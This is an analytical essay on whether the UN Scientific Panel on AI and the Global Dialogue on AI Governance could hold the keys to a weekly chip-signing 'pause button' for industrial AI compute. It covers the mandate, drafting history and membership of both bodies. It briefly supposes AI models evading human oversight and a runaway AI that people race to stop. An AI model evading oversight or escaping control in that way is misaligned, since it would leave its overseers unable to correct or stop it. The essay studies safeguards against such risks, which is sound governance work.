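# The UN's Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance as Possible Holders of Signing Keys for AI Compute

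## What would a holder of a signing key for AI chips have to do?

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. At the frontier, it comes mostly from specialised chips, which companies install in very large numbers in data centres. Training produces a new model, while inference is the work the chips do each time somebody puts a question to an existing model. The chips are an obvious place to look for a way to slow or stop AI, since data centres are harder to copy than software.

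A signing key for AI compute would be a secret number that an institution could use to authorize AI chips, week after week, to keep working. If the institution stopped using the key, the chips would stop working. No such system is in operation. The idea raises an institutional question as much as a technical one, because somebody would have to hold the keys.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of 40 experts whom the Assembly appoints, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly UN meeting of governments and other participants. Nobody seems to have proposed either as a key holder, so whether they could do the job is a hypothetical question. Answering it requires a fairly exact description of the job.

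### Signatures and keys

A digital signature is a short piece of data that proves who approved a message. The signer has two linked numbers, a secret signing key and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses a mathematical procedure to produce the signature from the message and the signing key. Anyone with the public key can then run a check that succeeds only if the signature was made from exactly that message and that signing key. The public key can be shared safely because it is of no practical help in forging a signature.

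A chip could be built with the public key inside it. Each week, the institution would sign a message such as "AI hardware may run in week 14 of 2028". The chip would fetch the message over the internet, check the signature and run for another week. If no valid signature arrived, it would stop. Because the chip's permission would expire by itself, the institution would not need to send an "off" command that someone could block.

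### Buterin's proposal

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, suggested putting such keys under international control. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes the goal as being able to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical period. He thinks that a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work, and that a cut of this size could decide a fast contest between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it. Press reports, including one in Windows Central, called the idea a "global soft pause button".

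A long essay describes the mechanism in only a few sentences. Manufacturers would fit industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, with a trusted chip that the owner cannot easily tamper with. Once a week the chip would check for a signature from each of three "major international bodies", at least one of them with no military affiliation. The hardware would keep running only if all three signatures were present, which is a 3-of-3 rule.

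The signatures would also be device-independent. The weekly message names no particular machine, so a signature that works for one chip works for every chip. A signer might still try to give the signature privately to a favoured user. As an optional remedy, Buterin suggests having the chip demand a zero-knowledge proof (which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else) that the signatures have been published on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read. Everyone could then use them, so there would be no practical way to let one data centre run while the others stand idle.

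So the key holders can only stop all the chips under the scheme or let them all run. They cannot choose a 30 per cent cut, spare hospitals or stop one reckless company. The figure of 90 to 99 per cent is the share of compute that Buterin wants the scheme to reach. He deliberately leaves out the rest to avoid kill switches in laptops and draconian measures against small countries. The lock would also exist only in hardware made after the rule begins. Unless owners had to retrofit their older chips, which he does not discuss, the scheme would cover little compute at first and more as data centres replaced their stock.

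Buterin's rule is also blunter than a more recent proposal. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that existing models would keep answering questions. Under Buterin's rule, a missing signature would stop both training and inference on hardware that carries the lock, so every pause, including an accidental one, would be more disruptive.

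Buterin's first choice is liability, which would make the users, deployers and developers of AI, and perhaps the owners of any equipment it hijacks, pay for the damage it does. He would turn to the hardware lock only if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular". He concedes that liability does little about militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. Governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, but a hardware lock with signatures good for all machines or none would make such exemptions much harder to grant.

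Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits on its hardware. Buterin finds that risky and would rather limit everyone equally, even though this requires the hard work of cooperation. He thinks that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, and he calls both liability and the hardware pause temporary stopgaps.

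One critic told Buterin that the suggestion was naive without military enforcement, "which clearly won't happen". Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, as Coinlive reports, but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult to some extent. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain how chipmakers and their governments would come to accept the lock.

He also names no institution, and his phrase "major international bodies" doesn't show that he had the UN in mind. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, he warned against the "naive" solution of creating one powerful organisation and handing it all the power, which he compared to a Big Brother without escape. In the 2025 essay he blames centralised thinking for the failure of the World Health Organization, a UN agency, to acknowledge for years that Covid spreads through the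 air. He doesn't say why he splits the switch among three holders, but his wider views suggest that he wants a global brake that no single body controls.

Buterin has since returned to the subject several times, apparently without changing the lock's design. In December 2025 he responded to US Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a moratorium on AI data centres. He argued that policymakers and engineers should build a pause button able to cut compute by 90 to 99 per cent, rather than slow AI at once, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025). ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) adds that he stressed the decentralisation of computing power.

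In July 2026 he addressed when a halt should begin. An Israeli news report, Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג*, describes "slowdown triggers", conditions fixed in advance that would set off a temporary halt, such as a global pandemic, a jump in unemployment caused by automation, or signs that people were losing control of the technology. The 2025 essay mentions only "warning signs", which leaves the key holder to judge what counts as one. A list of triggers would make part of the decision a question of fact, but somebody would still have to rule on whether a trigger had occurred, and identifying "signs of losing control" would take judgment.

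By November 2026, Buterin had become more favourable to an immediate slowdown. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, quotes a post of 8 November in which he called a slowdown in "compute hyper-scaling" "quite net good", since better algorithms would soon make up for it and the world needs the time to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological risks. A few weeks later he criticised "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories would gain a lead over less trusted ones and then push for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he was worried about mistrust among the laboratories and centralised control over advanced AI. Judging by this coverage, the question of who should sign remains as open as it was in January 2025.

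### How often would the chips stop by accident?

The number of signatures the chips require greatly affects how often they would stop by accident. Under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule, one missing signature stops them, whereas under a 2-of-3 rule, which he does not propose, any two signatures keep them running. Suppose each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance of missing any given week by accident, independently of the others, because a staff member falls ill, a server fails or a committee lacks a quorum. Each holder would then miss about one week every nineteen years, which is already very reliable for an office.

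Under 3-of-3 the chips get through a week only if nobody misses, which has a probability of 0.999³. A year has 52 weeks and therefore 156 signatures, all of which must arrive:

0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.855

That leaves about a 14 per cent chance that the chips halt by accident at least once in a given year. On average, an accidental halt would happen every six or seven years.

Under 2-of-3 a halt takes two misses in the same week. There are three possible pairs, plus the case where all three miss:

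3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

Over 52 weeks this comes to about 0.016 per cent, or one accidental halt roughly every 6,400 years. The 0.1 per cent is an assumption, and readers who find it too optimistic for international organisations can substitute another figure. The table also covers a less punctual office and a real emergency in which each holder refuses to sign with a given probability.

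| | 3-of-3 rule | 2-of-3 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental halt in a year, each holder missing 0.1% of weeks | 14% | 0.016% |
| Accidental halt in a year, each holder missing 1% of weeks | 79% | 1.5% |
| Holders who must refuse in order to pause the chips | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of a pause in an emergency, each holder refusing with probability 20% | 49% | 10% |
| Chance of a pause in an emergency, each holder refusing with probability 50% | 88% | 50% |

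The lower rows support Buterin's 3-of-3 version. If the main danger is that timid or captured institutions will keep approving the chips while something goes badly wrong, it helps that any single holder willing to refuse can stop everything. This also strengthens his clause about a non-military signer, because that signer can halt the chips alone under 3-of-3 but could be outvoted by two holders with military ties under 2-of-3. The drawback of 3-of-3 is that one holder can also stop the world's industrial AI hardware by mistake, out of malice or under pressure from a government that is losing the race.

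The calculation's weakest assumption is that the holders fail independently. Suppose a shared cause, such as a funding crisis at a common parent organisation, stops two holders from signing at the same time in one week out of ten thousand. Under a 2-of-3 rule, this alone would halt the chips in about 0.5 per cent of years, roughly thirty times the figure above. The Panel and the Dialogue would share this risk because both are inside the UN system, so they would make poor co-signers even if each were a good signer.

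Signing several weeks ahead would prevent most accidental shutdowns. But the chips would then keep running for those weeks after a holder decided to stop them, which may be too slow to help much in the kind of emergency Buterin has in mind.

### Four requirements

A key holder would need, above all, the authority to decide whether the world's industrial AI hardware may run. Even when signing is routine, each signature permits that hardware to run, and each refusal stops it, against the will of companies and governments with a great deal of money at stake. A body with a mandate to study and report may recommend a pause, but it has no authority to impose one by withholding its signature. The holder would also need rules for deadlock. In most organisations a split vote leaves things as they were, but if a key holder cannot agree to sign, the chips shut down. Its rules would have to settle who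 may refuse to sign, on what grounds, and who may start signing again.

The holder must also be able to decide every week, and at short notice in an emergency. If warning signs appear the day before a signature is due, it has one day to decide, because signing would let the chips run for another week. A two-year pause would require it to refuse 104 times in a row, presumably under growing pressure to sign. A body that meets a few times a year could delegate routine signing to a standing officer or a small committee, but that delegate would in effect hold the key and have to meet the same requirements.

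Independence is harder to define, because a holder can have too little or too much of it. Under a 3-of-3 rule, any state that can instruct a holder, cut off its funding or dismiss its members at will has a veto over everyone's compute. A holder that nobody can remove is hardly better, and comes close to the organisation without escape that Buterin warned of in 2024. The people who decide must therefore be appointed, and be removable for misconduct or incapacity, through a process that no single government controls.

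Lastly, the holder has to protect the key from theft and loss. A pause depends on withholding the key's signature, so a thief who copied the key could undermine the pause by forging that signature. A fire that destroyed the only copy would start a pause that nobody had chosen.

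## What may the Panel and the Dialogue do under their mandates?

Authority is the most important of the four requirements for a key holder, and neither UN body has it. Their founding text, the UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), lets the Panel write reports and the Dialogue hold discussions, but it gives neither of them control over anybody's computers. Anyone who wanted to give either body a key would have to start from the resolution's preamble and twelve numbered paragraphs.

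### What the Panel may do

Paragraph 1 establishes the Panel "within the United Nations", with 40 members who serve in their personal capacity for three years. Its main task is to issue scientific assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

That phrase means the Panel may inform a policy choice but not recommend or make one. It could report, for example, that several independent tests had found models evading human oversight, and that newer models were better at it. It could probably also describe what a compute pause would cost and how much it might help, but it couldn't tell governments to order one. Deciding each week whether to sign goes well beyond advice, so the Panel would exceed its mandate by signing, even in a week with no sign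 of danger, as much as by refusing.

The words "existing research" further limit the Panel's job to assessing what others have found. The Assembly gave it no right to enter a data centre, test an unreleased model or demand a company's records, so if the first signs of trouble appeared inside a laboratory, the Panel would have to wait for somebody to reveal them. That would be a serious handicap for a key holder, who needs current information.

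Paragraph 1 also lets the Panel produce thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". These are probably its most flexible tool, but the wording is ambiguous. The Assembly asked for one annual summary report "including thematic briefs", which could mean that the briefs belong inside the report or that the Panel may publish them at any time. The United Nations' earlier *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) was clearer, and would have given the Panel "the flexibility to issue specialized briefs". If the Panel may publish briefs at any time, it could issue one soon after a frightening incident. A key holder might find that brief very useful, but would still have to make the decision itself.

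Under the rest of paragraph 1, the Panel's members elect two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three Vice-Chairs. They may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The Co-Chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year, in a session meant for hearing governments' views, and the Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue. The resolution doesn't require governments to approve the report, which gives the Panel some freedom, but it doesn't require them to act on it either.

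The Panel could not give routine signing to a small working group, because a working group can only do part of the Panel's own work, which doesn't include signing. The Assembly also set no quorum, majority or tie-break for the Panel's decisions. Forty scientists can write a report without these rules because they can describe their disagreements in the text, but they can't record disagreement in a signature.

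Paragraphs 2 and 3 cover conflicts of interest and appointments, which bear on the Panel's independence more than on its powers.

### What the Dialogue may do

Under paragraph 4, the Dialogue is "a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". It brings together governments and "all relevant stakeholders", such as companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its stated purposes are to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030) and to close the digital divides between and within countries.

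The paragraph lists seven topics, including safe and trustworthy AI systems, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. A discussion of compute pauses would fit under safety or oversight. The resolution mentions computing power only once, where the Assembly wants to build capacity in high-performance computing in developing countries.

Paragraph 5 limits the Dialogue to two days a year, alongside other UN meetings and alternating between Geneva and New York. Paragraph 6 puts the 2026 meeting alongside a summit of the UN's International Telecommunication Union and the 2027 meeting alongside a forum on science and technology. Each meeting has a plenary with a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions.

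The President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each Dialogue (paragraph 7), who choose the main topics and draft their own summary of the discussion. The resolution provides for no vote on the summary. A vote would be hard to hold because the Dialogue has participants rather than members, and nobody has decided whose votes would count. The Dialogue is more of an event than an organisation, and it has no standing council or executive that could handle questions about signatures after the two days are over.

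Paragraph 8 comes closest to providing for a collective decision. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies. Governments could in principle use these consultations to agree that the world should prepare a way of pausing compute. That would be a significant political signal, but it would only be an input to the review.

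The last four paragraphs, which are mostly administrative, cover capacity-building, secretariat support, voluntary contributions and the Assembly's option to reconsider both bodies' terms of reference during the same review.

### What neither body may do

The twelve paragraphs don't allow either body to inspect a data centre, license a chip or a model, issue a binding order, or punish anyone for ignoring one. The Assembly didn't impose duties on AI companies either. Paragraph 9 merely encourages other UN agencies to take the two bodies' contributions "into consideration", and only in their work on capacity-building.

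Neither body has an emergency procedure. Nobody has the job of calling the Dialogue together between its annual meetings, and nobody has to notify the Panel of a dangerous incident. The Panel's members could presumably arrange an urgent call, since the resolution doesn't limit how often they meet among themselves, but afterwards they could at most publish a brief.

The Assembly gave the Panel and the Dialogue each a list of things to do, and signing authorizations for chips is on neither list. The resolution doesn't forbid them to sign, but it would be strange to infer a power over other people's hardware from that silence, since the same reasoning would give them any power the resolution doesn't forbid. Whether the Assembly could add such a power later is a harder question that depends on more than this resolution.

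The preamble also limits the activities of both bodies to "the non-military domain", but Buterin's proposal is meant to cover armies too. The Panel's current mandate wouldn't even let it assess the military side of a decision under that proposal.

The limit does not satisfy his wish for a signer with no military affiliation, because an expert who studies only civilian AI can still have ties to a defence ministry. Nor is the limit necessary for that wish, since a civilian institution can study military AI.

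### Fifty-two signatures between two reports

Buterin's chips would need a new signature every week. The two bodies work to a much slower calendar:

| Event | How often | Weekly signatures due from one event to the next |
|---|---|---|
| The Panel's annual report | Once a year | 52 |
| The Panel's updates to the Assembly | Up to twice a year | About 26, if evenly spaced |
| The Dialogue | Up to two days a year | About 52 |

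The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). If the chips had already carried the lock and alarming evidence had appeared on 8 July, about 25 signatures would have fallen due before the end of the year, with the next Dialogue not until 2027. The Panel's Co-Chairs had briefed the Assembly on 19 June, and a United Nations transcript shows that the chair of that session expected them to return up to twice a year. They might therefore have had one more chance to address the Assembly in 2026.

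A two-year pause would require 104 refusals and be even harder to fit into this calendar. In those two years, the Panel would publish two annual reports and give at most four updates, and the Dialogue would meet for at most four days.

The meeting schedule is a weaker objection to the Panel than to the Dialogue. The Panel's forty experts, or five of them, could hold a video call every week if they had the time and staff. The Dialogue would first have to become a different kind of body, with a permanent membership and people who could act between meetings.

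### The Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact

Governments created two advisory bodies after stronger options had already been considered. In 2023 the Secretary-General convened a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose interim report that December considered functions ranging from regular scientific assessment to the harder tasks of monitoring risks, coordinating emergency responses and holding states to binding norms.

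The Body's final report, in September 2024, did not recommend an international AI agency at that stage. The Body preferred lighter arrangements that would connect existing efforts and fill the gaps between them. But it said that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need to consider an institution with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers. A key holder would need roughly those powers, so the Body's caution about an agency applies at least as strongly to a signing key.

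The final report recommended both a scientific panel and a global dialogue, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). Both ideas had already appeared in an early draft of the Compact, which CADE, a civil society project that follows digital policy, summarised in *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*. So the final report added support for the two bodies, but it can't have been the only source.

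The General Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on reforming international cooperation. In the Compact, governments decided to establish the Panel and start the Dialogue. The Panel was to promote scientific understanding by assessing AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, and the Dialogue was to be a discussion involving governments and all relevant stakeholders. Governments left the details to another round of talks, but these basic roles were already fairly settled.

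### How the drafts changed in 2025

The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks as co-facilitators. The timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) begins with a consultation on 17 January 2025 and lists five readings of the first full draft (the "zero draft") and three of its first revision.

The co-facilitators' elements paper of 28 February, in some ways the most ambitious document of the process, proposed that the Panel do horizon scanning, offer "early warnings" about fast-moving AI technologies and initiate research on gaps in countries' capacity. Early warnings would have been valuable to a key holder, even one outside the UN. But the paper already described the Dialogue's outputs as non-binding.

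The table below compares the zero draft, three revisions and the final text. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, reproduces the zero draft's 23 operative paragraphs alongside its own comments (ICC, 2025). The United Nations published the second revision as *Terms of Reference and Modalities* and kept that title for the third and fourth revisions.

| Text | Size of the Panel | The Panel's outputs | Non-military limit | Political result |
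|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Expert Committee of 20, Advisory Committee of 40 | "Timely and adaptive outputs", including one annual report | None in the operative paragraphs | Co-Chairs' summary |
| Revision 2, 4 June | 40 | One annual "non-prescriptive" report on existing research, including briefs; one update a year | Describes only the Compact | A chapter on AI in the Compact's review |
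| Revision 3, 24 June | 40 | The same report, but up to two updates a year | Covers the resolution | A separate Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Revision 4, 17 July | 40 | As in revision 3 | Covers the resolution and both bodies' activities | A negotiated declaration |
| Final text, 26 August | 40 | As in revision 3 | As in revision 4 | Consultations on "common understandings" |

The zero draft, which came less than three weeks after the elements paper, no longer included the early warnings. ICC objected to the zero draft's phrase "undertaking analysis" and asked for a clear statement that the Panel doesn't conduct new research. The first revision, on 15 May, restricted the Panel's task to synthesising and analysing existing research, as CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports.

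There is little evidence that the business lobby brought about this change. The elements paper had already proposed that the Panel draw on existing initiatives, and governments may have had their own reasons to avoid duplicating work. "Capabilities" also disappeared from the list of things the Panel should assess, although ICC's suggested wording had kept it. A key holder would most want to hear about dangerous capabilities, which the Panel can probably still cover under "risks".

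The word "non-prescriptive" first appeared in the second revision of the draft resolution. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) treats it as a clarification. That seems fair, because the elements paper had proposed only that the Panel inform policy decisions. The published record doesn't show who asked for the word.

The first revision had replaced the zero draft's two committees with a single Panel of 40 and added a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year. The Plenary would have discussed the Panel's work, helped to choose the committee that appointed its members, and set the date and place of the next Dialogue. That would have given governments a standing forum for AI and a more natural body to give new powers to later. The second revision dropped the Plenary less than three weeks later. Global Partners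 Digital (2025), a civil society group, called that revision "a clear regression", but it was referring to the independent appointment committee and a Dialogue open to all stakeholders, not to any power over compute.

Outside the negotiations, the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford put forward a design with more political weight in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). The design would have added a council of 40 member states to approve the experts and the final report, if necessary by a two-thirds majority. The council could amend the experts' text by the same majority, and any state could record its dissent in a footnote.

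This alternative to the adopted design would have solved one of a key holder's problems by giving the body a rule for reaching a decision when its members disagree. But those decisions were about reports, and the proposal, though fairly generous, was an attempt to build a better adviser. The council would have met three times a year and the expert committee monthly, so four or five signatures would still have come due between the experts' meetings.

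### Who asked for the non-military limit?

Successive drafts of the resolution widened the military limit. In the second revision, the preamble only described the Compact as an agreement about the non-military domain. The third revision, in June, applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the fourth, in July, extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) presents the June change as an explicit clarification. The July change matters more for a possible key holder because it restricts what the bodies may do as well as what the resolution is about.

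In the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software, Russia's delegate insisted that the two bodies' activities "should be strictly limited to the non-military domain". He argued that other forums already dealt with military AI, among them the UN Disarmament Commission and a group of government experts on autonomous weapons. His statement shows that Russia supported the limit, but it doesn't establish that Russia wrote it. Other military powers also had reasons to want the limit, and governments did most of their bargaining in private. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, describes closed negotiations to which stakeholders received only two invitations.

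The final draft doesn't help to identify the authors either. The UN General Assembly's catalogue lists the Assembly's President as the draft's submitter, rather than sponsoring countries, which can hint at who wanted a resolution.

### The argument over a political result

The record shows the governments' wishes more clearly on paragraph 8. The first revision envisaged a General Assembly declaration on AI governance. The second reduced this to a chapter in the review of the Compact. The third went further than either and asked for a separate Assembly resolution, which proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025).

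On 17 July the co-facilitators tried to settle the text with a fourth revision, in which governments would negotiate a declaration instead. In their covering note, *Letter from the Co-Facilitators*, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) placed it under a silence procedure until one o'clock the next afternoon, meaning that it would go through unless a government objected before then. *AI governance cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision, dated 1 August, so a government probably did object. In the resolution the Assembly adopted on 26 August, "consultations" on "common understandings" had replaced "negotiations" on a "declaration".

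The Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, had wanted more, and said in its statement that day that it had stressed the need for "a clear outcome for the dialogue" and for continuity under a strong intergovernmental framework (Group of 77, 2025). Months earlier, ICC had by contrast supported non-binding outcomes, so that participants could exchange experience without being drawn into arguments over wording.

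The United States objected even to the weakened version. Its delegate told the Assembly that agreeing on areas of common understanding was unnecessary and would be inconsistent with "open and frank discussions", according to the UN transcript. She described the Panel as a "non-binding" scientific process and rejected attempts by global bodies to "assert undue influence over AI governance".

Iran's delegate wanted governments to have more control. He accepted contributions from companies and other stakeholders, but only in a supporting role. He also insisted on reading paragraphs 5, 6 and 8 in line with the prerogatives of member states. The European Union had cared most about the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to all stakeholders. Its speaker admitted that the process had been "tougher than expected" and that the bloc wasn't entirely satisfied with the text.

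According to the UN General Assembly record, the resolution passed without a vote, although Argentina dissociated itself from the whole text and the United States from a few passages. No delegate who spoke in favor of the resolution in the transcript asked for a power to inspect, license or stop anything. The dispute over paragraph 8 was about whether governments should negotiate a statement of principles.

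## Who chooses the Panel's members, and would that method suit key holders?

Governments left the choice of the Panel's members largely to the UN Secretary-General, who proposes all 40 experts for the General Assembly to appoint. This method produced a well-qualified group whose members are better protected from government orders than diplomats would be. It would suit key holders less well, mainly because it allows people who work for AI companies to serve and ends all 40 terms on the same day.

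### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

Under the resolution, Secretary-General António Guterres held an open call with published criteria from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required applicants to fill in a form and email a CV of at most three pages. The criteria were outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. Guterres also had to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations.

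The United Nations' *FAQ* reports that more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, which is about 65 for each seat. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies then reviewed the applications. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres called this review independent. The review may well have been independent of governments, but the same three bodies now supply staff to the Panel's secretariat.

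The UN doesn't seem to have published the reviewers' scores, a shortlist or its reasons for choosing these 40 members. The Inquirer reports that the United States complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the Panel, and that complaint has some basis.

Guterres announced his list of proposed members on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly appointed everyone on the list eight days later by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

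Members serve in their personal capacity and don't represent a government or an employer. UN employees may not join. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and "affiliation" apparently means an employer. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have the maximum of two professors on the Panel, but ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counts four of its own people among the members.

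The UN General Assembly also requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and to keep doing so if appointed. The UN draft of 4 June 2025 only encouraged disclosure, but the draft of 17 July required it.

### Who the 40 are

The Panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as Co-Chairs. Bengio is a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, the leading prize in his field. Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

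The table sorts the names on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page by the UN's electoral groups, which place the United States and Türkiye with Western Europe.

| UN regional group | Members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
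| Africa | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |

The Western group has about 15 per cent of the UN's member states but nearly 40 per cent of the Panel's seats. That probably does little harm to a scientific report, but it would matter more if the Panel had to vote on signatures. If signing required two-thirds of the 40 members, or 27 votes, any 14 members could stop the chips, and the Western group has 15. The members are not delegates and might never vote as a bloc, but governments outside the group would surely notice that it had enough votes to block a signature.

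Nationality is also only a rough guide to where members work and who pays them. Only two members are US nationals, but at least ten work for a US university or a company with a US owner. Four of the eight African members have their main posts at universities in Europe or North America. Limiting how many members share a nationality therefore curbs one country's influence less than it seems to.

About thirty members come from computer science or engineering. The others include a philosopher, two physicists, an economist, a physician and a specialist in children's rights online.

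Six members work at established companies that develop or sell AI. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Joëlle Barral is a senior director at Google DeepMind, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank that builds its own AI models.

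Another four members run or helped to found smaller firms, and Jian Wang of China founded Alibaba Cloud, so at least eleven of the 40 have or have had a business interest in the field. The United Nations nevertheless describes the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". Since several of them have such ties, this can only describe how they are supposed to behave on the Panel.

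Close links to governments are harder to count because many professors work at public universities, but at least five members have stronger government ties than that. Neznamov also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Leslie Teo works for the national programme AI Singapore. Wang runs Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed institute in China.

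### Experts on AI, or people who can run a switch?

The open call asked for specialists in subjects from robotics and language models to climate science and international law. It did not ask for experience of running an organisation or making decisions in an emergency. That was sensible for a panel that writes reports, but a key holder has to make a decision every week, sometimes with poor evidence.

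The *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) describes this difficulty as an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act by the time policymakers have good evidence. Scientists can often respond to weak evidence by saying it is weak and asking for more, but a key holder who did so would still have to sign or refuse in the meantime.

Some members have management experience. Wang built a large cloud business, and Bilal Mateen, the physician, has led a portfolio of more than $250 million in digital health and AI research. But no biography on the UN's page mentions running a regulator or an emergency service. A better panel of key holders might combine a few AI researchers with former judges, nuclear regulators or central bankers, and the UN could probably find them through a different open call.

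It would also need to examine candidates more thoroughly than a form and a short CV allow. The UN asks much more of candidates for Secretary-General. Its *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General* describes vision statements, disclosures of campaign financing, and public question sessions on the internet. Key holders could shut down far more than most Secretaries-General could, so a public hearing seems a modest requirement.

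### Why disclosure would not be enough

Neither the resolution nor the open call bars people who work for AI companies. Panel members may keep such jobs, and presumably shares in the companies, as long as they disclose them. Disclosure can work fairly well for a report, because readers who know that an author works for Meta can discount its claims about Meta.

They can only do that if they see the disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that no individual declarations were available when the Panel's report came out in July. They compare the Panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review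 them. They propose publishing all declarations and setting up a conflict-of-interest committee, with rules requiring members to stand aside from matters in which they have an interest.

Recusal would improve the Panel, since a member from Microsoft could let others draft any passage on Microsoft. It would hardly work for key holders, because every signature affects every AI company, so a member who worked for one would have to stand aside every week. The only workable rule would be to bar AI company employees altogether, and probably to forbid key holders from owning AI shares or joining an AI company soon after leaving.

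A ban like that might lead a key holder to misread a warning sign, because company researchers often know more than outsiders about the most advanced models. But these researchers could advise the key holder without having a vote. With 2,600 applicants for 40 places, the UN would also have had plenty of other candidates.

Tucker and colleagues raise a second concern that would also apply to key holders. They find it unclear why the report gives so much space to advanced models and catastrophic risk, and note that this emphasis matches the research of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity. But if researchers like them held a key, AI companies would say they had prejudged the evidence, and a ban on company jobs would not answer that objection.

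### What would happen on 11 February 2029?

All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029. A delay in appointing a new Panel would make a report slightly late, but if all of a key holder's members left on the same day without replacements, the chips would stop working within a week.

The first selection took twenty weeks from the opening of the call to the appointments. If the UN began the next one only when the old terms had run out, the chips would miss about twenty signatures. Even if the UN appointed new members on time, there could be a gap. The first members met and elected Co-Chairs 19 days after their appointment, and two or three signatures would have fallen due by then.

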